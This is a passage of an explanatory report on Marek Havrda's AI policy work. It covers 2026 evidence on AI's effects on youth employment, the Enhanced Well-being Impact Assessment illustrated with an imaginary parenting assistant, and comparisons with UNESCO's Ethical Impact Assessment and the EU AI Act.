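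The people plan could answer the objection only if it had to include specific commitments, and Havrda does not say what they would be. Without them, a company could draw up a clear plan to dismiss half its staff. A stricter version might require companies to retrain workers or keep them for several years, and to repay the tax benefit if they did not. But companies would accept those duties only if they cost less than the benefit, and €1,800 does not pay for much retraining. A condition strict enough to cancel the extra incentive to automate would leave companies little reason to apply. The measure might achieve the more modest aim of improving how companies handle automation they were already planning.

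For education, the group considered legal pressure, because seat belt laws had changed attitudes to road safety. It also wanted new rules not to hamper competitiveness, a condition Havrda and Millership had set a year earlier.

### The forecasts and the labour market in 2026

AI had not caused mass unemployment by mid-2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of US firms with 3.5 million to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed of five groups of occupations, sorted by how exposed their tasks were to AI. The European Training Foundation's *The Impact of AI on Labour Markets* (2026), a review of earlier research, also puts the effect on total employment close to zero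 and notes that AI can fully automate very few jobs. McKinsey's forecast runs to 2030, but job losses would have to speed up greatly to reach even its lower figure.

Young people have had a harder time, at least in some countries. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied permanent contracts in France. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, they combined administrative records of hiring and departures from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of companies' AI use, and had a language model rate how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and separated jobs in which AI might replace people from jobs with little exposure to it.

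| Study | What it measured among young workers | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (US) | Change in employment, ages 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| Bergeaud and colleagues (France) | Change in permanent hires, ages 21–29, November 2022 to March 2026 | −28% | −7.5% |
| Statistics Canada, in CityNews | Hiring rate, ages 15–29, in the six months before November 2022 and before August 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

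The American figures mean that employment in the more exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Companies mainly hired fewer young people rather than letting more of them go. In France, departures from permanent jobs fell by 23% among young people in the most exposed occupations. The Banque de France found no significant difference in total employment between companies that used AI intensively and others.

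In Canada, by contrast, youth hiring fell more in jobs with little exposure. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, told CityNews that it was hard to separate the effects of AI from those of tariffs, immigration and the pandemic. For example, hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people. *The Weakest Link*, another study of young Canadians, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in their unemployment to weak hiring. Weak hiring alone is therefore poor evidence that AI is responsible.

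Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the American gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference than ADP's records do. But it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs, and it grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, and was flat or rising where AI mostly assists people. Interest rates would not obviously produce that difference, so AI probably explains at least part of the gap.

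If so, Havrda and Millership were right to expect early effects on office work, and their doubts about training people for simple coding look sensible. But their plans for retraining mostly concern people who lose a job, while the people most affected so far are those seeking their first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers did worse in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, and that experienced workers did better where knowledge comes from practice. People get much of that practice in junior jobs, so the difficulty of getting a first job is a problem for the essay's emphasis on learning by doing. A people plan that required companies to take on trainees would address this better than one that protected only existing staff.

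The forecast about gig work has held only in part. The European Training Foundation reports early signs that freelance platforms offer fewer writing jobs, which fits the idea of AI gig workers. But it also expects gig work to grow because AI companies need people to label data and moderate content, often for low pay and under close surveillance. Havrda's 2019 warning about human autonomy has some support, since the review found that low-skilled workers, especially in warehouses and on platforms, often lose control over their work when software manages them.

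Super-labour is harder to judge because payroll records do not measure how much three people can produce, though rising employment among experienced workers whom AI assists is consistent with it. The European Training Foundation also found that inexperienced workers often gain more from AI's help with tasks such as research and report writing. If that continues, AI might spread expertise more widely than Havrda and Millership expected.

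Employment figures also do not measure who receives the gains. Labour's share of national income, the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits, is a better guide. A lasting fall in that share would support the prediction that taxes on labour will bring in relatively less, and strengthen the case for spreading ownership. It would not prove that AI was responsible, or necessarily mean that workers had become poorer. If labour's share fell from 60% to 50% while the economy grew by a quarter, workers' total income would still rise by about 4%. To test the claim that matters most to Havrda and Millership, researchers would have to track what the poorest people can buy, including public services, over many years.

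Genre and Parpais report on a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees said they used generative AI. The firms expected it to moderately reduce employment over the next three years.

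## How would Havrda make AI ethics principles checkable?

Besides jobs and incomes, AI can affect people's privacy, their habits and how fairly institutions treat them. By 2020, many organisations had promised to handle such effects well. Havrda and Rakova cite one review that discusses 84 sets of AI principles. Another compared 36 documents from governments, companies and civil society and found eight common themes: safety, privacy, fairness, human control, accountability, openness about how a system works, responsible conduct by the professionals who build it, and the promotion of human values.

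A company can endorse all eight principles without changing its product. Havrda and Rakova warn that adopting principles in name only can dilute responsibility and lead to "ethics washing", in which a company talks about ethics mainly to look responsible. Outsiders cannot easily object, because there is no agreed way to check whether a company follows a principle such as respect for human autonomy.

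Havrda co-wrote a proposal, the Enhanced Well-being Impact Assessment (EWIA), to check AI ethics principles by repeatedly measuring a system's effects on people's well-being and rights. It uses the definition of well-being from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which covers people's quality of life today and the natural, economic, human and social resources that will sustain it. Well-being also has a subjective side, which includes people's moods and satisfaction with their lives.

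### How the assessment works

The EWIA follows the pattern of a regulatory impact assessment, the kind of study Havrda had worked on in government:

1. The developer identifies everyone the system may affect, including people who never use it.
2. Together with those people and with outside experts, such as academics and human rights groups, it lists the likely effects, good and bad.
3. They choose metrics for each effect and collect them on a dashboard. Some metrics are technical, while others come from asking people about their experience.
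4. The developer assesses the system before deployment and keeps measuring afterwards, at intervals that suit each metric.
5. It fixes the problems it finds. Everyone involved then goes back over the list and adds any effects they had not foreseen.

Havrda and Rakova contrast this with a checklist. Most effects are a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no answer can hide the trade-offs between them. Also, nobody has to look at a checklist again once the product is on sale.

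### An assistant for parents

Havrda and Rakova illustrate the method with an imaginary multinational, Company X, which is developing an AI assistant that suggests to parents games to play together, texts to read aloud and online content for children. Company X hopes the assistant will help disadvantaged families in particular, but worries that parents will spend less time with their children and that children will become addicted to the technology. Company X plans a pilot in one city and consults parents, nurseries, kindergartens, regulators, local government and civil society groups.

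One suggested privacy metric is how well users understand which data the system collects and how it uses them. Another is whether the system stores only the data it needs. The assistant might need to know a child's age and reading level, but it is unlikely to need a recording of the family's dinner.

To assess fairness, evaluators could check how well the training data represent the local population and ask users whether they feel the system discriminates against them. An assistant trained mostly on books in the majority language might be of little use to families who speak another language at home.

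The promotion of human values is the easiest theme to measure because researchers have established questions about life satisfaction, mood and inequality. Company X could compare the results for disadvantaged families with those for everyone else, since it would miss its own goal if only well-off families benefited.

Human control is harder to check. Havrda and Rakova want to monitor whether a system manipulates people's preferences or creates addictive behaviour, and whether users notice attempts to influence them. They also want to measure how easy users find it to opt out of an automated decision, and how easily they can get a person to review one. They think attempts to nudge users should require the users' explicit consent.

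Ease of opting out is fairly simple to test. An evaluator could ask 100 parents to turn off personalised suggestions, then record how many succeed and how long it takes. Addiction is harder to test, because an hour of reading with a parent and an hour of watching videos alone look the same in a record of screen time. Evaluators would have to ask what the child was doing and how often the parents had tried and failed to limit it. Manipulation may be the hardest to detect, since people whose preferences a system has changed may be happy with the result. Havrda and Rakova say that researchers still need to define metrics for such situations. This gap is significant because Havrda warned in 2019 that the loss of human autonomy was one of the dangers of AI.

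### Did the assistant cause the change?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that families with the assistant read together for 30 minutes a day before the pilot and 36 minutes afterwards. In a comparison group without the assistant, reading also rose, from 30 minutes to 33, perhaps because of a library campaign. The estimated effect of the assistant is therefore (36 − 30) − (33 − 30) = 3 minutes, rather than the 6 minutes Company X might claim. The comparison group is used to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if nobody had deployed the system.

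This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. That may be false if parents chose whether to join the pilot, since the keenest might have started reading more anyway. Havrda and Rakova therefore favour randomised trials where possible. Technology companies already run similar experiments, called A/B tests, when they show a new feature to only some users.

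The groups also need to be large enough. If changes in reading time had a standard deviation of 15 minutes, a pilot with 100 families in each group would give a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 7 minutes, so the assistant might have had no effect. With 1,000 families in each group, the interval would be about 1.7 to 4.3 minutes. Even then, an average effect of 3 minutes could mean that half the families gained 10 minutes and the other half lost 4.

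The method has a more serious problem when effects spread beyond users. If parents pass the assistant's suggestions on to friends in the comparison group, those friends will read more too, and the estimate will be too low.

Effects on democracy are an extreme case. Suppose a recommendation system favours angry political posts, and politicians become angrier in response. People who have never used the system hear the same speeches. If trust in elections falls by 5 points among both users and non-users, comparing the two groups gives an estimated effect of zero, even if the system caused the whole decline.

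Havrda and Rakova suggest that evaluators can compare regions instead of individuals, by introducing the system in only one of two similar regions. This captures effects that spread within a region, but it can miss effects on national politics, because those reach both regions. Comparing countries leaves few cases, and countries differ in many other ways. Havrda and Rakova acknowledge that the causal links between algorithms, echo chambers and the erosion of democracy are unclear, and they call for more research on effects on society as a whole. For now, their method suits a reading assistant much better than a social network.

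### A shared testing system

Measuring all this would be expensive, and few companies have the expertise. Havrda and Rakova propose that governments or non-profit organisations help build a shared testing system and let companies use it for free. Trusted bodies such as the OECD, IEEE or consumer organisations could support it. The system would help companies decide what data to gather, how often, and how to analyse them.

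Companies would use it voluntarily and would at first receive the results in confidence. Havrda and Rakova expect them to take part to protect their reputations, catch problems during a pilot and prepare for regulation. Governments would gain evidence for future rules and a place to test them.

Confidentiality makes some sense because a company is more likely to look for problems if it does not have to publish them. But Havrda and Rakova do not say when the public would get the results, or whether the testers could warn parents if they found the assistant was harming children.

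### Objections to the EWIA

Companies with something to hide can stay out of a voluntary system, so it may mostly test the products that need testing least. Recent figures suggest that few companies assess AI's impacts voluntarily. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, and the Thomson Reuters Foundation examined 2,972 companies, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. Of these, 44% had an AI strategy, according to another article on the findings, Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report*. Only 11% said they assessed AI's environmental impact, and 7% its impact on human rights. The figures come from public disclosures and survey answers, so some companies may do assessments without disclosing them. Still, concern for reputation does not seem to have persuaded many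 companies to assess these impacts.

Companies that do take part may game the metrics. If bonuses at Company X depended on reading time, its engineers could count every minute a story was open on the screen. Havrda and Rakova acknowledge this risk. They would use a broad set of metrics, revise it regularly and have third parties check the quality of the system. But frequent revision makes results from different years harder to compare, so it would help to keep a few metrics fixed.

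Values can also conflict. To find out whether children use the assistant compulsively, Company X has to collect more data on them by recording when and for how long they use it. A dashboard can show this conflict, but somebody still has to decide what to do about it. Havrda and Rakova leave such trade-offs, including those between safety and privacy, to future research.

Combining everything into one score would be worse, because small benefits for many people could outweigh a serious violation of a few people's rights. The EWIA includes human rights metrics, but they protect those people only if a violation is a reason to stop, regardless of the other results.

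Havrda and Rakova report no trial of the EWIA. They describe their metrics as illustrations and expect the testing system, once it exists, to help validate the approach. They present the EWIA as a supplement to ethics codes, certification, technical standards and design methods. That limit is sensible, but it makes failure harder to recognise, because supporters can always say that another tool should have caught the problem. The best test would be to apply their own method to the EWIA, by randomly assigning it to some AI projects and checking whether those teams found and fixed more problems than the others.

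### Standards and meetings

The EWIA builds on IEEE 7010, the 2020 well-being standard that Havrda co-wrote, according to his official biography. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), members of the working group that produced the standard, explain in their paper *IEEE 7010* that it is a "recommended practice", which sets out what organisations should do. It is weaker than a full standard, which sets out what they must do, but stronger than a guide.

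An organisation following IEEE 7010 first analyses its system and consults users and other affected people. It then chooses indicators from twelve areas of life, such as health, work and community, and records each indicator's source and its reason for choosing it. The indicators come from established well-being research, but many describe whole countries, so organisations may adapt them to a product's smaller group of users. The organisation collects data at the start and again over time. Havrda and Rakova apply this process to the eight ethical themes and add plans for comparison groups and a shared testing system.

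Havrda had already presented the central idea in February 2020, at the first meeting of the OECD's network of AI experts in Paris. GoodAI reports that Havrda recommended using social science methods to assess AI's intended and unintended effects on well-being and fundamental freedoms, starting with pilot projects.

That month, Havrda also organised a workshop in Brussels with Wendell Wallach of Yale University and the City of Prague. The participants included European Commission staff and experts from member states and civil society. They called for metrics for the effects of AI and of the rules governing it, and suggested testing both in cities. They also thought outside standards bodies were more promising than industry self-regulation, which often fails. These ideas resemble Havrda's, but GoodAI's *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020) presents them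 as the participants' views. The workshop's confidentiality rule barred anyone from revealing who said what.

The workshop helped prepare for the International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI), planned for 16–18 April 2020 at the National Museum in Prague. Six weeks before the congress, the pandemic forced the organisers to change their plans, and ICGAI held smaller online events in 2021 instead. The first, in March, was about cooperation between AI governance initiatives (Carnegie Council, *Catalyzing Cooperation*, 2021). The second, in April, was about who should have a say (Carnegie Council, *ICGAI*, 2021). The congress's main proposal was a Global Governance Network for AI. The organisers did not expect any new international body to have enforcement powers, at least at first.

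### UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment

Impact assessment made more progress at UNESCO, whose 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. GoodAI (2021) writes that Havrda helped draft it for a year and a half, through regional consultations and support for the European Commission's position. The company says his contributions led to the passages on testing AI thoroughly before deployment and on ethical impact assessments.

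The published tool lists no individual authors, so it can't be used to check the Prague Summit biography's statement that Havrda led its development. Based on the dates, he could have led the early work. Paris Peace Forum's *Ethical Impact Assessment for AI* (2021) describes UNESCO's project to develop the method, which was under way while Havrda was still at GoodAI. UNESCO was still working on it in 2022, according to ITU's *WSIS Action Line C10*, and by then Havrda was in government.

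UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a long questionnaire, mainly for public officials who are buying an AI system. It begins with the project's purpose and whether AI is a proportionate way to achieve it. If a city wanted to buy Company X's assistant, its officials would have to consider whether they could reach the same goal without an algorithm, perhaps by paying people to read with children. This is an advantage over the EWIA, which starts after somebody has decided to build the system. Officials must also check that nobody intends to use the system for social scoring or mass surveillance, both of which UNESCO's recommendation rules out.

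The officials then work through UNESCO's principles. For each, they describe their safeguards and list possible benefits and harms. They rate every harm by its gravity (from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic"), how many people it would affect and for how long, how easy it would be to put right, and how likely it is. They should consult affected people, revisit the questionnaire regularly and, ideally, publish the answers.

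Much of this is close to the EWIA, but UNESCO relies mainly on judgement, whereas Havrda and Rakova want measurement. The questionnaire covers how well a system has achieved its aim but doesn't require a comparison group, so officials in the reading example could report the full 6-minute increase as a success. UNESCO acknowledges that ratings of severity depend partly on the "arbitrary judgement of project teams". The advantage of UNESCO's approach is that a public body can complete the assessment without running an experiment.

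UNESCO and GobLab UAI, a public innovation laboratory at a Chilean university, have tried the tool in three countries. Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI* describes what happened:

- In Colombia, the city of Bogotá assessed Chatico, its chatbot for residents. The exercise raised questions about how the city managed residents' data and whether it supervised the chatbot well enough.
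- In Peru, five public bodies assessed systems for work such as agriculture, energy regulation and education. They found that the tool needed to adapt to very different uses.
- In Paraguay, a private company, Excelsis, tried it on a chatbot for company data and found gaps between the assessment and the country's regulations.

A team typically needed one or two half-day sessions. Participants said the assessment started discussions they had not had before, and some called it transformative. They also asked for plainer language, an interactive online version, separate modules, and more environmental and social indicators. UNESCO is using their suggestions to revise the tool. The pilots provide reasonable evidence that the questionnaire helps officials notice problems, but not that the chatbots made anyone using them better off. The sessions could not measure that, and the published accounts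 do not describe what the institutions changed afterwards.

### The EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, how people will supervise it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify a market surveillance authority of the results.

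These organisations have more time to prepare because the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to the uses that Article 27 covers.

| | EWIA | UNESCO's tool | AI Act assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Developers, with affected groups and outside experts | Mainly public bodies buying AI | Public bodies and some companies using high-risk AI |
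| When | Before and after deployment | From the design stage, then at intervals | Before first use, with updates if details change |
| Main evidence | Measured effects, if possible with a comparison group | The team's answers and ratings | A description of risks and safeguards |
| Who gets the results | The company, at first | The public, if the organisation publishes them | A market surveillance authority |
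| Compulsory | No | No | Yes, from December 2027 |

The AI Act is enforceable, unlike the EWIA, but its scope is narrower. Article 27 probably wouldn't apply to Company X's assistant, because the Act's high-risk uses in education mostly concern admissions, grading and exams, and parents would use the assistant at home. The Act bans some manipulative AI that causes significant harm, but a regulator would need evidence of both the manipulation and the harm. Measurements like those Havrda and Rakova propose could provide some of that evidence.

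An organisation may also want to do more than the law requires. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises researchers on combining the rights assessment with an ethics assessment, though this advice is not official EU guidance. UNESCO's tool would combine well with the legal assessment because its rating scheme already draws on human rights impact assessment, including Mantelero's earlier work.

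### Havrda in government

The Czech Republic held the presidency of the Council of the EU when member states agreed on their negotiating position on the AI Act in December 2022. Ivan Bartoš, Deputy Prime Minister for Digitalisation, spoke for the presidency on the Act. Havrda may have contributed, since GoodAI had expected his new job to include digital governance. His Prague Summit biography says he helped coordinate Czech positions on EU policies and supported the presidency, but it lists no specific work on the AI Act or Czech AI strategy.

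Havrda did speak publicly about AI that month, at the first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Prague, where UNESCO officially launched its Ethical Impact Assessment. According to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Czernin Palace hosted the Global Forum*, Havrda said AI has "enormous potential" to help with global problems such as climate change, if people use it in line with general ethical standards. Havrda also welcomed the exchange of "concrete practices" between ministers and experts. The remarks fit the earlier work but add no detail to it, as one might expect from a deputy minister at a diplomatic event. GoodAI still took part in the discussion of impact assessment. According to its *Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Rosa gave the private sector's view at a roundtable.
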